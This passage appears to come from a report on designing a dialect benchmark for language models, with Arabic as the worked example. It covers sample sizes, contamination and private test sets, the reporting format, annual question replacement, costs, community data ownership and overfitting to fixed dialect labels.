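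In the regional part, the only fair way to compare places is by the model's shortfall against local people. With 300 questions per place and a model that differs from people on 30% of them, a comparison between two places could detect a difference of about 12.5 points. This is enough to detect the 17-point difference that RegioZH found between GPT-5.1's shortfalls in Singapore and on the Mainland, but not small gaps. The local people should vary in age, schooling and neighbourhood, because differences between speakers can add more error than differences between questions.

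### Keeping the questions out of training data

*Contamination* happens when a model has seen test questions during training, and it can create a false gap between a standard variety and a dialect. Suppose a model would get 80% right in both, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the standard questions because they were online. It would score 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85% in the standard and 80% in the dialect, and the 5-point gap would come entirely from memorisation. Tests translated from a well-known English or Arabic exam run this risk. If the dialect versions also leak, the gap may shrink in later models even if they are no better at the dialect.

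Grandury and colleagues had not yet checked La Leaderboard for contamination when they published, but they advised creators of new datasets to require registration before download. TELEIA's creators published an adapted version of their test and kept the original private, so that comparing a model's scores on the two can later reveal memorised questions. Keeping all the test data private, as the Spanish leaderboard ODESIA does, prevents outsiders from repeating the measurements.

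*Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese speech competition that used an open and a hidden test set with different speakers. The same three systems came first, second and third on both sets, which suggests that the leading teams had not simply adapted to the open recordings. The Arabic benchmark could do the same by publishing 200 further questions and keeping the 1,200 scored ones private.

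Test questions can't be kept completely secret when the models run on a company's servers, because every test sends the questions to the company. The organisers can ask for a written promise not to store them, but they should assume that the questions become less secret each year, and they will eventually have to write new ones.

### Reporting and replacing questions

Every yearly report would use the same table for each model. The table would give the model's scores on the original and reworded standard-language versions and on each dialect, with margins of error, and show how far the model scores below people. The lowest dialect score would have its own line. Fixing the format in advance would prevent a developer from quoting the average one year and the largest improvement the next.

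The lowest of six dialect scores is partly the result of bad luck. The organisers can correct for this by splitting the questions in two, using one half to identify the worst dialect and the other half to report its score. Bad luck in the first half then doesn't affect the reported score. With 600 questions in each half, the margin of error on that dialect's gap would be about 2.4 points either way.

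Models eventually answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly. Vals AI has archived a multilingual test of school mathematics, noting that models were close to the limit of what it could measure. The best model scored 90.4% even in Bengali, the hardest language. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes rebuilding a computer-security test from recent vulnerabilities because of concerns about contamination.

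The organisers of a dialect benchmark can replace a fifth of its 1,200 questions every year and publish the retired ones. The new questions will be a little easier or harder than the old, and the organisers have to separate this from changes in the models. They can do so by running two or three open models, whose files never change, on every edition. If such a model has a dialect gap of 5 points on the old questions and 7 on the new ones, the extra 2 points come from the questions. Commercial models are unsuitable because companies update and withdraw them.

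Each year, the same kind of writers should produce the new questions by the same rules, without looking at any model's answers. If the organisers kept only questions that a leading model had failed in Moroccan, that selection alone would widen the Moroccan gap.

### Cost and control

This design would cost about $80,000, which is expensive for a research group. Writing and reviewing 1,200 questions at 13 minutes each takes 260 hours per version. Three speakers answering each question for a minute add 60 hours, and 300 regional questions per dialect, at half an hour each, add 150. At $25.40 an hour, each of the six dialects costs about $12,000 and the reworded standard costs about $8,000. The total excludes the original questions, computing and the coordinator's salary. Platzgummer and colleagues put the cost of MMLU-ProX, an exam test in 29 languages, at nearly the same figure. Replacing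 a fifth of the questions each year would cost about $16,000.

$80,000 is a small amount for a company that trains large models, and a reasonable public expense for a language with millions of speakers. Cost is a much stronger objection for small dialects. Cornish English would need about as many hours of work as Cairo Arabic, from far fewer available speakers, who might also agree less about the result. For such dialects, the organisers could use 450 questions, enough to detect a gap of about 4 points at the same rate of flips, and state that the benchmark could not detect smaller gaps.

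A benchmark also collects text from communities that have often seen outsiders take their data. Platzgummer and colleagues argue for *data sovereignty*, meaning that speakers control how their language data is used, and suggest that community organisations look after the data and audit the models. In the Arabic example, the association in Casablanca could own the Moroccan questions, license them for testing only and withdraw them if somebody breaks the terms. This would help keep the questions private, but outside researchers couldn't easily check the test, so the association would have to let independent reviewers see a sample.

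Handing control to a community doesn't settle who speaks for it. Platzgummer and colleagues warn that a faction may start policing what counts as authentic speech. Publishing the spread of reviewers' opinions along with the verdict makes this easier to notice. If a community declines to take part, the table should show an empty cell instead of a zero.

### Hardened boundaries and teaching to the test

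Dialects change gradually from town to town, but a benchmark has a fixed list of them. Once a benchmark lists "Moroccan" as a dialect, developers will train for it, and every chatbot may end up writing the Moroccan spoken in Casablanca. *AL-QASIDA* shows that fixed labels also distort scores. A short Arabic sentence can be correct in the dialects of several countries, so a program that has to assign it to exactly one will mark some correct replies as wrong. The paper therefore uses the probability of the requested dialect instead of a single label.

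The organisers can soften the boundaries between dialects further by letting reviewers mark a question as natural in several places, and by recording each writer's town and age group so that others can regroup the results later. NADI's 2026 test recorded 18 city dialects within six countries, so its results can be grouped by city or by country. Some artificial boundaries will remain, because scoring a continuum requires dividing it somewhere, but testing only the standard variety draws a much harsher one.

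Developers will also optimise for the test, which is partly its purpose. Extra training on Moroccan exam questions is welcome if it helps Moroccans with their other questions too. But a model may instead learn the format, the writers' favourite words or the list of dialects. NADI's results show how large that effect can be. The organisers' baseline program for identifying spoken dialects was right 81.2% of the time on recordings like those it had learned from and 28.7% on newly collected ones. The best competing system reached 56.2% on the new recordings.

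Sullivan and colleagues told the teams that the new recordings would come from a known list of 20 countries, but not which ones to expect. In another task, they included four subject areas that were absent from the practice data. The Arabic benchmark could also add an unannounced seventh dialect and a new topic each year. If the gaps in the six listed dialects narrow while the gap in the unannounced one stays the same, the developers have trained their models for the listed dialects.
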